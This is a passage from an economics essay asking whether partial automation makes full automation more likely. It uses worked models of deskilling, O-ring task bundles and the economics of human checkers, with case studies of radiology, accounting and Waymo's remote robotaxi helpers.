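In the 1970s Harry Braverman argued that employers have reasons to divide work even without machines. As *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises his argument, managers break up skilled jobs because the pieces need less training and cost less, and because workers who see only a fragment of the process have less say over how to do it. Later scholars complicated his account of the relation between workers and owners. The argument matters for the ratchet because employers gain from simplifying the work even if no machine ever arrives, so they need not be planning the second round of automation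 during the first.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) extends the pattern to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, Ford's assembly line and Toyota's production system, and describes each as specialising work and then automating it. The paper generalises from famous cases and leaves out firms that standardised a job but never automated it, so we cannot tell from it how often standardising a job leads to automating it.

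One round of automation could make the next more profitable in two ways. When the building supplies firm moves its bills from ten branches to one office, it has to write down rules that each branch's clerk knew from memory, such as which discounts to accept and how large a difference justifies a phone call. A software developer could then use the rules written for clerks as a specification. Splitting the work can also let the firm cut a job sooner. One clerk with ten tasks keeps a job until machines can do all ten. If the firm reorganises the work so that each of five clerks does two of those tasks, automating any clerk's two tasks can remove a whole job.

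Data from past work also help make further automation profitable. In the model that Farboodi, Koh and Xia set out in *Data-Driven Automation*, every task produces data, whether people or machines do it, and those data improve machines at that task and sometimes at related ones. Labour therefore "trains its own replacement". If data links of this kind connect all tasks, directly or through other tasks, machines eventually do everything. But unless the stock of machines and computers grows, the share of tasks left to people falls slowly, as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If tasks are easy to substitute for one another and no such links exist, machines can concentrate on the tasks with the most data while automation of other tasks reverses.

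Whether this favours a particular employer depends on who holds the records. Farboodi and colleagues mention law firms' past cases and call transcripts, which a company can use to adapt a general AI system to its own work. A competitor without those files would get a worse system from the same supplier, so this would be dependence in the strict sense. They also describe AI developers building simulated offices, with an email inbox and a web browser, to train systems for entire white-collar jobs. Those systems would work just as well for an employer that had never automated anything.

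### Does AI make the remaining jobs simpler?

If the first round of AI helps prepare jobs for the next, it should leave them narrower and more standardised. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) gives one reason why it might. In its model, an employer can observe whether the result is good but not how carefully someone works. Careful work takes effort c_H and always succeeds, while casual work takes less effort, c_L, and succeeds with probability q. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the employer has to pay at least (c_H − c_L)/(1 − q) for a good result.

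Suppose careful work costs the worker 10, casual work costs 4, and casual work succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The employer must pay 20 to get careful work. If AI makes both easier but helps more with casual work, so that the costs fall to 9 and 1, the employer must pay about 27 for careful work.

If a good result is worth 60 to the firm and the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the firm makes 40 from the careful job and 38 from the casual one without AI. With AI, it makes 33 from the careful job and 41 from the casual one, so it stops paying for care and judgement and redesigns the job around standard, adequate work. Fahn and colleagues call this a modern form of Braverman's deskilling. But the worker is still employed at the end of their model, so showing that the firm will cut the simpler job next takes a further argument.

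Automation does not simplify jobs in every model. Gans finds that it splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that someone else can use its output without knowing the background. If running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context, the job tends to become broader. In the accounts office, software that produces a clean list of unpaid bills would let the firm move the remaining work elsewhere. If the software instead needed someone who remembers why one supplier always bills twice, the clerk would have more to do.

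Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. AI reduces the skill a job needs, which makes it cheaper to combine several tasks in one role, but it can also make it cheaper to pass work between people, which favours narrow roles. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) likewise describes two scenarios for manufacturing. Operators get more complex work and more autonomy in one, and simplified tasks and more procedures in the other.

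Even when a job does get simpler, employers may not replace the workers quickly. Computers simplified the work of the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study, yet the number of these clerks had almost tripled by 2018. The simpler job may still prove easier to automate.

More recent evidence comes from freelance work, where clients can buy a single task without hiring anyone. Chin, Kala and colleagues compared job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork with a sample of ChatGPT conversations in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the results.

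Some of their results fit the preparation story. Content writing is easy to specify and hand over, and postings for it fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. If ChatGPT were substituting for freelancers, categories of work more prominent in ChatGPT use than they had been on Upwork would lose share on Upwork, and less prominent ones would gain it. This happened in 43 of 63 categories. Data entry, which is highly standardised, also lost share between early 2025 and early 2026. But it made up only 0.37 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations, so if the work was automated, other software probably did it.

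Chin and colleagues find that postings involving AI ask for slightly more tasks than other postings, and combine tasks that clients rarely put together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets are also about 52 per cent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. This counts against the idea that AI generally breaks work into smaller pieces. But the study compares AI projects with other projects, rather than following the same job before and after AI arrived. Clients who now do the simple parts themselves with ChatGPT no longer post them, so the remaining projects would look broader even if nobody had redesigned the work.

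## When does the remaining human work become more valuable?

Automating part of a job can also make an employer less willing to automate the rest, because the worker may then do the remaining work much better. If so, the first round of automation protects the job, contrary to premise 3 of the ratchet argument.

### The O-ring model

*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them up, which makes sense when one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

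Imas sets out the algebra. A job has n tasks and the worker has h hours. Each hour spent on a task adds a units of quality to it. Machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, and the worker divides the hours equally among the other n − k, so

output = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

Suppose a manager has four hours for four tasks: scheduling, budgets, reports and negotiations. Let a = 1 and θ = 1, so that a machine does each task exactly as well as the manager does in one hour.

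| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Machine quality needed to take the next task without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | no person | 1 | – |

Output quadruples even though the machines are no better than the manager was. All of the gain comes from the focus effect. If the firm then automates the negotiations and dismisses the manager, output falls back to 1.

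The last column matters most for the ratchet because each round of automation raises the quality that the next machine needs. The first machine can be less than half as good as the manager, because the manager's extra attention to the other three tasks makes up for the difference. Once only one task is left, the manager spends all four hours on it, so a machine must reach quality 4 to replace that work without loss.

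Saving the manager's wage lowers that bar. Suppose a unit of output is worth $100 a day, the manager earns $200 a day, the last machine rents for $25 a day, and the firm has already paid for the other three. With the manager, the firm produces $400 of output a day and keeps $200 after paying the wage. Without the manager, it keeps 100θ − 25 dollars, which is more than $200 if θ is above 2.25. If the manager earns $300, θ only has to be above 1.25. So the employer may accept a large drop in quality to save a large salary, and the focus effect tends to make salaries larger.

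In the model, the value of a machine also depends a little on whether the firm already has one. At θ = 1, the first machine adds 1.37 units of output and the second adds 1.63. If each machine costs the equivalent of 1.4 units, buying both is worthwhile but buying only the first is not, which is why Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles. At a cost of 1.6 units, a firm with no machines would buy neither, while a firm that already owned the first would buy the second. Employers in the model therefore have some reason to continue automating in the middle of the process, but a strong reason to stop before the last task.

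The strength of that reason depends on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality. If quality rises only with the square root of the time, output in the example peaks at 2, and the last machine needs a quality of 2 instead of 4. If extra time adds nothing, there is no focus effect and the machine only has to match the original worker. Four times the preparation may well improve a negotiation, but it probably won't improve a clerk's phone call to a supplier about a duplicate bill. Even a large focus effect saves jobs only if customers want the extra output, which again depends on the elasticity of demand.

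### Weak and strong bundles

In the O-ring model, one person does all the tasks that machines do not. Garicano and colleagues ask what it would cost the firm to separate those tasks. In their two-task model, AI can either help a person with one task within the existing job or do that task alone while a person does the other.

A job whose tasks are cheap to separate is called a weak bundle, and its workers lose out once demand for the product is inelastic enough. If the tasks are expensive to separate, the job is a strong bundle, and the worker keeps the whole job and a larger share of what customers pay.

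In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano describes three things that strengthen a bundle of tasks. The first is unpredictable demand. A customer may ring about a small fault and turn out to have a serious problem with the account. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that switching between the AI and people on such calls would cost too much. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at the next, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. The third is that when AI drafts and a person signs, it can be hard to tell whose mistake caused a bad result, and clients and regulators want somebody to hold responsible.

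Accounting has both kinds of job. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated accounting and auditing jobs as 94 per cent likely to be automated. A decade later the United States had 1.6 million accountants and auditors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5 per cent by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6 per cent. Garicano's explanation is that clerks record transactions, a task that is easy to separate out, while accountants interpret the law for a particular client and are responsible for the audit.

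Travel agents' work was a partly weak bundle. Online booking took over the searching and ticketing, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com years. Those who stayed moved towards planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano interprets this as automation taking the weak part of the bundle and leaving agents the strong part. But a reader of Silicon Continent pointed out that the average would also rise if the worst-paid agents left. Either way, more than half the jobs disappeared, so very large cuts can happen even when the remaining work is valuable.

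Another reader objected that a bundle is strong only until its tasks become easy to separate. An AI system that remembers the whole history of an account could handle the unpredictable call from start to finish. The objection seems right for the first two of Garicano's reasons, which describe what current systems do badly. But responsibility depends on laws and contracts, which better software doesn't change by itself.

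### Protected jobs and the jobs beneath them

When software takes over a task, the employer has to decide how to divide the remaining work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where radiologists classify images and advise other doctors, while separate technical staff check quality. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital could create one job that combines advising doctors with supervising the AI, or split the work between a senior clinician who only advises and a specialist who only supervises. A skill that hardly affected pay before, such as spotting when a model has gone wrong, could become central to somebody's job.

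In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans models how bundling can preserve the most senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. At a law firm, for example, an associate might read the documents while a partner decides what to argue. If software reads the documents and the partner can use it directly, the partner's job survives and may improve, but the firm no longer needs the associate.

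Studying only partners would suggest that AI had made lawyers more valuable, even though one round of automation had removed the associates. Gans also finds that small improvements in technology usually shift a little work between existing jobs, while a standardised interface or a change in the number of separate jobs reorganises the work all at once. So an employer may adjust its junior roles for years and then abolish one in a single step.

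### Radiologists

Radiology is the usual example of a job that AI was supposed to destroy but did not. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez in July 2026, for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 per cent since Hinton's forecast. Employers had 7,469 open postings in May, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton said in 2025 that the forecast had been only about image analysis.

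Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. The survey covered only about 177 radiologists, so the exact rise is uncertain. The longer trend is clearer, as the previous average of $520,000 was already 48 per cent higher than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress.

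This is not good evidence for the O-ring model, because there is little sign that AI has taken over some of radiologists' work or that they have used the time saved to do the rest better.

The first round of automation is far from complete. One estimate is that 48 per cent of American radiologists used AI at all in 2024, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) puts routine use at about 30 per cent in 2025. Mousa explains that most of the approved models detect a single finding in one type of image, and that their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital they were not trained on.

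It is also unclear whether AI frees much time. A radiologist who is president of a Michigan practice told Issue Number One that current tools add work and mental load, because somebody has to check their output. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to sort true detections from false ones. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) accepts that triage tools shorten the time to a diagnosis, but finds no documentation that radiologists then turn to harder work.

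Breast screening is the exception, because AI saves radiologists a lot of time there. In a Swedish trial, one radiologist supported by AI performed as well as the usual two, with 44 per cent less reading. In a British trial, replacing the second reader with AI cut human reading by 46 per cent. A radiologist remained accountable in both trials. Britain has about 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs, so hospitals can use the freed hours to fill gaps, and even savings this large need not lead to job cuts yet.

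Researchers who followed radiology staff at three hospitals in 2012 found that reading images took only 36 per cent of their time. Mousa and Herpfer both cite the variety of the radiologist's job to explain why it survives. But a reader of Works in Progress objected that the other 64 per cent includes teaching, hands-on procedures and meals. For a radiologist who mostly reads scans, the share of work that could be automated is probably much higher.

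There is better evidence that people still add something to the reading of scans. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists used AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Follow-up scans were more likely to confirm the radiologists' judgment when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged than when they dismissed one that it had. So the human check seems to be more valuable when the AI finds nothing.

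Scarcity and rising demand explain the numbers more simply than the focus effect does. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 per cent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 per cent more productive on CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs, and the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Recent pay also looks like the result of a shortage. Faster work can hardly account for a 9 per cent rise in pay, because the combined median workload of radiologists, anaesthesiologists and pathologists grew by only 1.8 per cent in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology among specialties seeing greatest year-over-year gains in compensation*. The data company MedScout found that hospitals are buying AI to add capacity rather than to replace radiologists, according to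 Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

The law also protects radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if they took on the regulatory challenge. Under his plan, described in Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, AI would do the first reading and radiologists would check only the abnormal results. Katz may be too optimistic about the technology, but at least one large employer would like to make the second round of cuts and says regulation is the obstacle. West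 (2025) concludes in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that such a protected profession is a poor guide to others.

Radiology does not yet show the loss of junior posts that Gans's model allows for. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worry that AI "may be eliminating the way in" by absorbing the routine work beginners learned from. They give no figures for this, and American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024.

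### Who gains when a job changes?

Even where the remaining work becomes more valuable, the current worker may not be good at it. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) estimates who would gain and who would lose.

In their model, an occupation gives each task a weight, which is the share of working time it takes. Suppose software takes over a task with a weight of 20 per cent, and the others have weights of 40, 30 and 10. The remaining weights grow in proportion, to 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. The effect of this shift on a worker's pay is roughly

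weight of the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task),

with skill on a scale where a difference of 0.1 means about 10 per cent more output. Someone whose skill at the automated task was 0.5 above their average for the rest loses 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10 per cent of pay. A colleague with the opposite strengths gains about 10 per cent. Changes that affect the whole occupation, such as a fall in the price of its output, come on top.

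Skills are hard to observe, so Freund and Mann inferred them from the jobs people chose, and what those jobs paid, in a long-running American survey. They grouped some 19,000 task descriptions into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type. They then assumed that language models automate the share of each type that an earlier study had rated fully automatable.

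In this projection, moderate exposure to AI raises pay on average, and high exposure lowers it. People tend to choose occupations that suit them, so if AI automates a small part of the job, they can spend more time on what they do best. If it automates a large part, that part usually includes what they were best at.

Outcomes vary widely around the averages, and both the largest gains and the largest losses go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. An earlier version of the paper, by Freund and Mann, describes how office staff who specialise in processing information leave and earn less, while colleagues who deal with customers or coordinate others stay and earn more. Many of those who stay and lose have no better option, because AI also lowers what they could earn in similar occupations.

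The main limitation of Freund and Mann's model for studying the ratchet is that everybody in it has a job. It can show that the remaining work suits some people better, but not whether an employer would keep as many of them. The model also compares occupations with different levels of exposure in a single scenario. It does not follow any occupation through successive rounds of automation, so the result does not show that pay rises in the early rounds and falls in the later ones.

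### How long does the protection last?

Every version of this argument requires at least one important task that a person does better than a machine, or that the law reserves for a person. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) concludes that, across the whole economy, automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the other steps, which become the bottleneck. Once machines can do every step, that demand falls.

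The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "task encroachment" for machines gradually taking over more of the tasks that people do. On this view, the focus effect is real but temporary, because machines will next take over the tasks that people move to. A commenter on Imas's newsletter described the change as sudden, with workers becoming more and more valuable until they no longer are.

The four-task example shows how this could happen. Before automation, the manager produces $100 of output a day, so the firm cannot pay more than that. After the firm installs three machines, the manager produces $400. If the best available machine for negotiations has a quality of 1, the firm would pay up to $325 to keep the manager. That maximum falls to $225 at a quality of 2, $125 at 3, and $25 at 4, even though the manager's work is as good as ever. If the manager could earn $150 elsewhere, the job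 ends when the machine's quality reaches 2.75, well before it matches the manager's.

Gans makes a similar point without the numbers. When full automation becomes credible, pay could rise or fall, because the worker's contribution may still be rising while the firm's alternative to the worker improves. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) adds that automation can reduce the value of work before it eliminates any jobs. If people find their work less meaningful once a machine could do it, employers may have to pay them more, which makes buying the machine more attractive.

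Nobody knows how long people will still be needed for the last task. In radiology, the ten years in Hinton's prediction have passed. In a June 2025 remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that there seemed to be no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers were growing. Mousa's evidence from hospitals suggests that this overstates what the tools could do in practice. If Narayanan is right, though, a machine that can do every listed task may still be unable to do the job, because the list leaves out something that employers pay for.

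Task encroachment is also not necessarily a ratchet. In the O-ring example, a firm that had automated nothing could buy the same three machines when the fourth became good enough, and then face the same choice about the manager as a firm that had automated years earlier. Improving technology, the rival explanation, would account for both the rise and the collapse in the manager's value.

The two firms would choose differently if earlier automation had raised the manager's pay at one of them and that firm could not lower it again. That firm, now paying $300, would replace the manager at a machine quality of 1.25, while a firm that had just installed the three machines and still paid $90 would wait until 3.35. The raise from the first round of automation would therefore lead the firm to replace the manager sooner.

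## When is a system good enough to remove the last person?

In many partly automated jobs, the last task left to a person is checking the machine's work. An employer that looks only at costs keeps the checker as long as the errors that a check prevents would cost more than the check. Let m be the machine's error rate, h the error rate after a person has checked its work, L the cost of an error to the employer, and c the cost of a check. The checker stays if

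(m − h) × L > c.

Suppose software at the building supplies firm approves bills for payment, and a clerk checks each approval at a cost of $2. The software alone gets 3 per cent of bills wrong, and the check cuts this to 0.5 per cent. A mistake might cost $50 (a small overpayment to chase up) or $500 (a large bill paid twice). The last two rows of the table show what happens if the software improves.

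| Cost of an error | Errors without a check | Errors with a check | Loss avoided per check | The $2 checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 3% | 0.5% | $1.25 | goes |
| $500 | 3% | 0.5% | $12.50 | stays |
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.5% | $1.50 | goes |
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.13% | $3.33 | stays |

A firm can have reason to remove the clerk even when the software alone performs worse than the software and the clerk together. In the first row, the firm drops the check even though errors then rise sixfold, because the extra errors cost less than the clerk.

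The last two rows differ in which mistakes the better software has stopped making. In the third row, it avoids only mistakes that the clerk would have caught, and the remaining 0.5 per cent are mistakes the clerk misses too, such as good forgeries. In the fourth, the clerk still catches five mistakes out of six, and the software's error rate would have to fall to about 0.48 per cent before the check cost more than it saved. An employer therefore can't tell from the error rate alone whether the checker is still worth the money. The employer also has to know that rate, and some cut posts before they have evidence that the system works well enough.

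Firms can also check only some of the work. If the clerk checks only the tenth of bills to which the software assigns the lowest confidence, checking costs an average of 20 cents across all bills. If that tenth contains 60 per cent of the mistakes the clerk would have caught by checking every bill, the firm avoids an average of 75 cents in losses per bill, even when a mistake costs only $50. A firm with a large pool of checkers would keep one in ten.

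The rule does not depend directly on what the firm automated earlier, so the ratchet claim holds only if earlier automation changes one of the four quantities. It could lower m if the firm trains its software on the mistakes its clerks corrected, or raise h if the clerks get worse at spotting mistakes.

### Who pays for the mistakes?

L is the cost of an error to the employer, which may be much less than the total cost. If a $500 mistake costs the firm $50 and its suppliers $450, each $2 check is worth only $1.25 to the firm. The firm therefore cuts the clerk's job, even though each check was preventing $12.50 of total losses. The job would be safer if the suppliers could sue for the other $450 or take their business elsewhere.

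Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, treat such costs as risks. They add the risks of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation to the direct cost of AI, and adjust the cost of people for risks such as mistakes and absence. In the basic model, the whole task goes to whichever is cheaper after these adjustments. Requiring a minimum share of human work can keep people involved even when AI is cheaper.

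Banerjee and colleagues also find that once using AI alone is the cheapest choice, it remains the cheapest or tied for cheapest. But they assume that the adjusted cost of AI never rises, that the cost of people stays the same and that switching costs almost nothing. These assumptions rule out conditions changing back, so the finding doesn't show whether the jobs would return if that happened.

If the law requires a responsible person, as crew rules do in aviation and rail, the employer must keep one regardless of the comparison. But an employer that keeps a checker only because of the law has no reason to pay for a careful check. If a signature is enough, the clerk may spend ten seconds on each bill, and the rule protects a few jobs without preventing many errors. Making the firm pay the full $500 would give it a reason to catch errors, but would also let it drop the clerk once the software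 was good enough.

### Is partial automation a lasting choice?

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, by Wensu Li and colleagues, gives the most detailed case for stopping short of full automation. In their model, a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and people do whatever the AI leaves. If W is the original wage bill for a task, v the share of the task that depends on vision, r(a) the share of that visual work saved by a system of accuracy a, and K(a) the cost of the system, the firm minimises

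W × (1 − v × r(a)) + K(a).

To estimate r, Li and colleagues assume that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty the AI leaves unresolved. For example, a system that narrows a scan from many possible findings to a few saves the radiologist part of the work. To estimate K, they trained an image-recognition model with 80 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of categories to distinguish.

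Greater accuracy soon required much more data and computing. In a task with two categories, a small system saved about 80 per cent of the visual work. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large raised the saving only to 91 per cent. With 500 categories, where the small system had left most of the work undone, the same expansion raised the saving much more, from 35 to 75 per cent.

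Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the work about how often employees make mistakes, and used a language model, with human checks, to estimate each task's complexity. If every firm has to develop its own system, automation saves money on about 11 per cent of the visual work, measured by wages. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. For the other 89 per cent, not automating is cheapest, mainly because most firms are too small to recover the cost of development.

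The result is very different when firms share a system. If one supplier serves the whole economy, automation is cost-effective for work that accounts for 99.6 per cent of these wages, and full automation alone for 95.8 per cent. Li and colleagues call this an upper bound and expect firms to share systems within industries sooner, but automation would still be cost-effective for about 97 per cent in that case. Their case for partial automation is therefore much stronger for firms that build their own AI than for firms that rent it.

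Falling AI costs weaken the case in the same way. Suppose software can do 90 per cent of a $60,000 job for $10,000 a year, and doing the last tenth would cost another $90,000. In pooled work, automating the last tenth saves $6,000 in wages, so the firm stops at 90 per cent until the price of that tenth falls fifteenfold. In fixed-post work, it saves the whole $60,000, so the price need fall by only a third. Li and colleagues assume that every hour saved reduces the wage bill, which makes partial automation look more durable than it would be in a fixed post.

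They also require the finished work to be as accurate as it is now, whatever a mistake costs. A firm whose mistakes cost $50 each might accept less accurate work and remove the person sooner.

### What happens to people who only monitor?

The checker can also become less valuable even if the machine doesn't change. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare faults, can pay close attention for only about half an hour, and lose skills they no longer use. When the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual and needs more skill than ordinary operation did.

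Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She also noted that the first monitors had learned the job by doing it, an advantage their successors would lack. This is happening in driverless trucking. Aurora (2026), a driverless truck developer, told a US senator that it had retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, to assist the trucks remotely. If the trucks succeed, there will be fewer licensed drivers to hire for this work.

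Suppose years of approving correct bills reduce the share of mistakes the accounts clerk catches from five in six to one in ten. The check now cuts errors only from 3 to 2.7 per cent. If a mistake costs $500, that saves $1.50 per bill, less than the $2 the check costs, so the firm cuts the job even though the software is no better than before. This is dependence in the strict sense, because a firm whose clerks still processed bills by hand could buy the same software and have good reason to keep a clerk to check it.

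But the firm would do better to keep the clerk. If processing some bills by hand keeps the clerk in practice and raises the cost of each check to $2.50, the firm still avoids $12.50 of losses. Loss of skill should lead the firm to cut the job only if practice is expensive or doesn't work, or if the firm fails to notice why its checker has become less useful. The last seems quite likely, because when a checker misses mistakes, few appear in the record.

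Some recent evidence suggests that AI has this effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared different patients in two periods, so something else may explain part of the fall. The doctors were still doing the examinations, so the result is weak evidence of how much skill people lose when they only monitor.

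Even people who keep their skills may use them less. Li and colleagues cite work by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who found that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. The next generation may learn less to begin with. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it.

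### Robotaxis

Robotaxi developers began by putting a safety driver in every car to watch the software and take over when it went wrong. Waymo, the leading American operator, now carries passengers without a driver and has remote helpers instead. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the helpers answer requests that the software sends when a situation is unclear, rather than watching particular cars, and the software can reject their advice. A request usually takes seconds, after which the helper returns to a common queue, so Waymo no longer needs one person per car.

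In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio is rough because not every car is on the road at once, and Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential. Keeping 70 positions filled day and night takes about 300 full-time employees.

The same figures suggest that Waymo still has helpers because sharing them among many cars, which eliminates most of the jobs, makes the remaining ones cheap to keep. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 for each hour that a helper is on duty. If a helper costs $30 an hour, that is less than $1 a ride. A driver at the same wage in every car would cost about $19 a ride if each car worked 12 hours a day. A shared helper therefore has to prevent less than $1 of damage per ride to be worth the cost, compared with about $19 for a safety driver.

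Other companies disclose less. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it questioned refused to say how often their helpers intervene. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, cites an older New York Times investigation of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. It found 1.5 workers for every Cruise car, with an intervention every few kilometres. That count may include more kinds of staff than Waymo's, but it illustrates how a company can take the driver out of the car without needing fewer people overall.

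The need for helpers seems to be falling. Waymo's letter to Markey reports that requests per mile have dropped "materially" and that staffing will change accordingly. Another developer, Motional, wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. But Motional gave only the share of one kind of request, so the total may have fallen by much less. It also wrote that routes reviewed by helpers can become training data "intended to reduce the need for assistance over time". The ratchet claim depends on this kind of link, in which helpers create records that make the company's system less reliant on them.

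The helpers can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once, a weakness the $2 check does not have. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a helper to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the requests created a backlog and added to congestion. If 300 cars ask for help in the same minute and each of 70 helpers needs a minute per request, the last car waits more than four minutes, whereas a safety driver in each car would be available immediately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

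Much of the harm from this failure fell on other people. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services during the power cut, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a report from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA). The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its stopped cars. Emergency crews have also taken on some of the driver's smaller tasks. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver would have woken him. Waymo has less reason to employ someone for this work when the fire service does it at little cost to the company.

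Helpers can also cause errors. Markey's office reported that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information. Such errors raise h in the threshold formula. Waymo retrains its helpers every six months and uses recordings of real events in their training, much as Bainbridge would have recommended. This training adds to the cost of keeping them.

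Waymo had more setbacks in 2026. On 4 July, fireworks and traffic jams disrupted its cars in San Francisco, and many ran out of battery and made the jams worse. Guillaud reports that the mayor then urged Congress to regulate robotaxis. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway on 5 November. Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas of the country where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

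Waymo responded to the errors by withdrawing its cars from some roads, but it kept running them without drivers on city streets. This is weak evidence of persistence, because the cars still worked well enough elsewhere and nothing had made drivers cheaper. The case also can't show what an ordinary taxi firm would do. Waymo's safety drivers were there to test the software, and taxi drivers who lose work to Waymo lose it to a competitor rather than to a second round of automation by their own employer.

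The freeway order makes Waymo pay for mistakes that might otherwise cost it little, such as driving into a closed lane when nobody is hurt. The restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Until then, Waymo loses its freeway fares, which gives it a reason to spend more on preventing further mistakes, whether through better software or more helpers.

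## Are automation cuts ever reversed?

An employer that cuts a post can create it again later, but it costs money both to automate the work and to switch back. Suppose a warehouse can replace one worker with a machine that costs $200,000 up front and $50,000 a year to run, and that its capital costs 10 per cent a year. Including $20,000 in interest on the purchase, the machine costs $70,000 a year, so the warehouse automates if the worker costs more than that.

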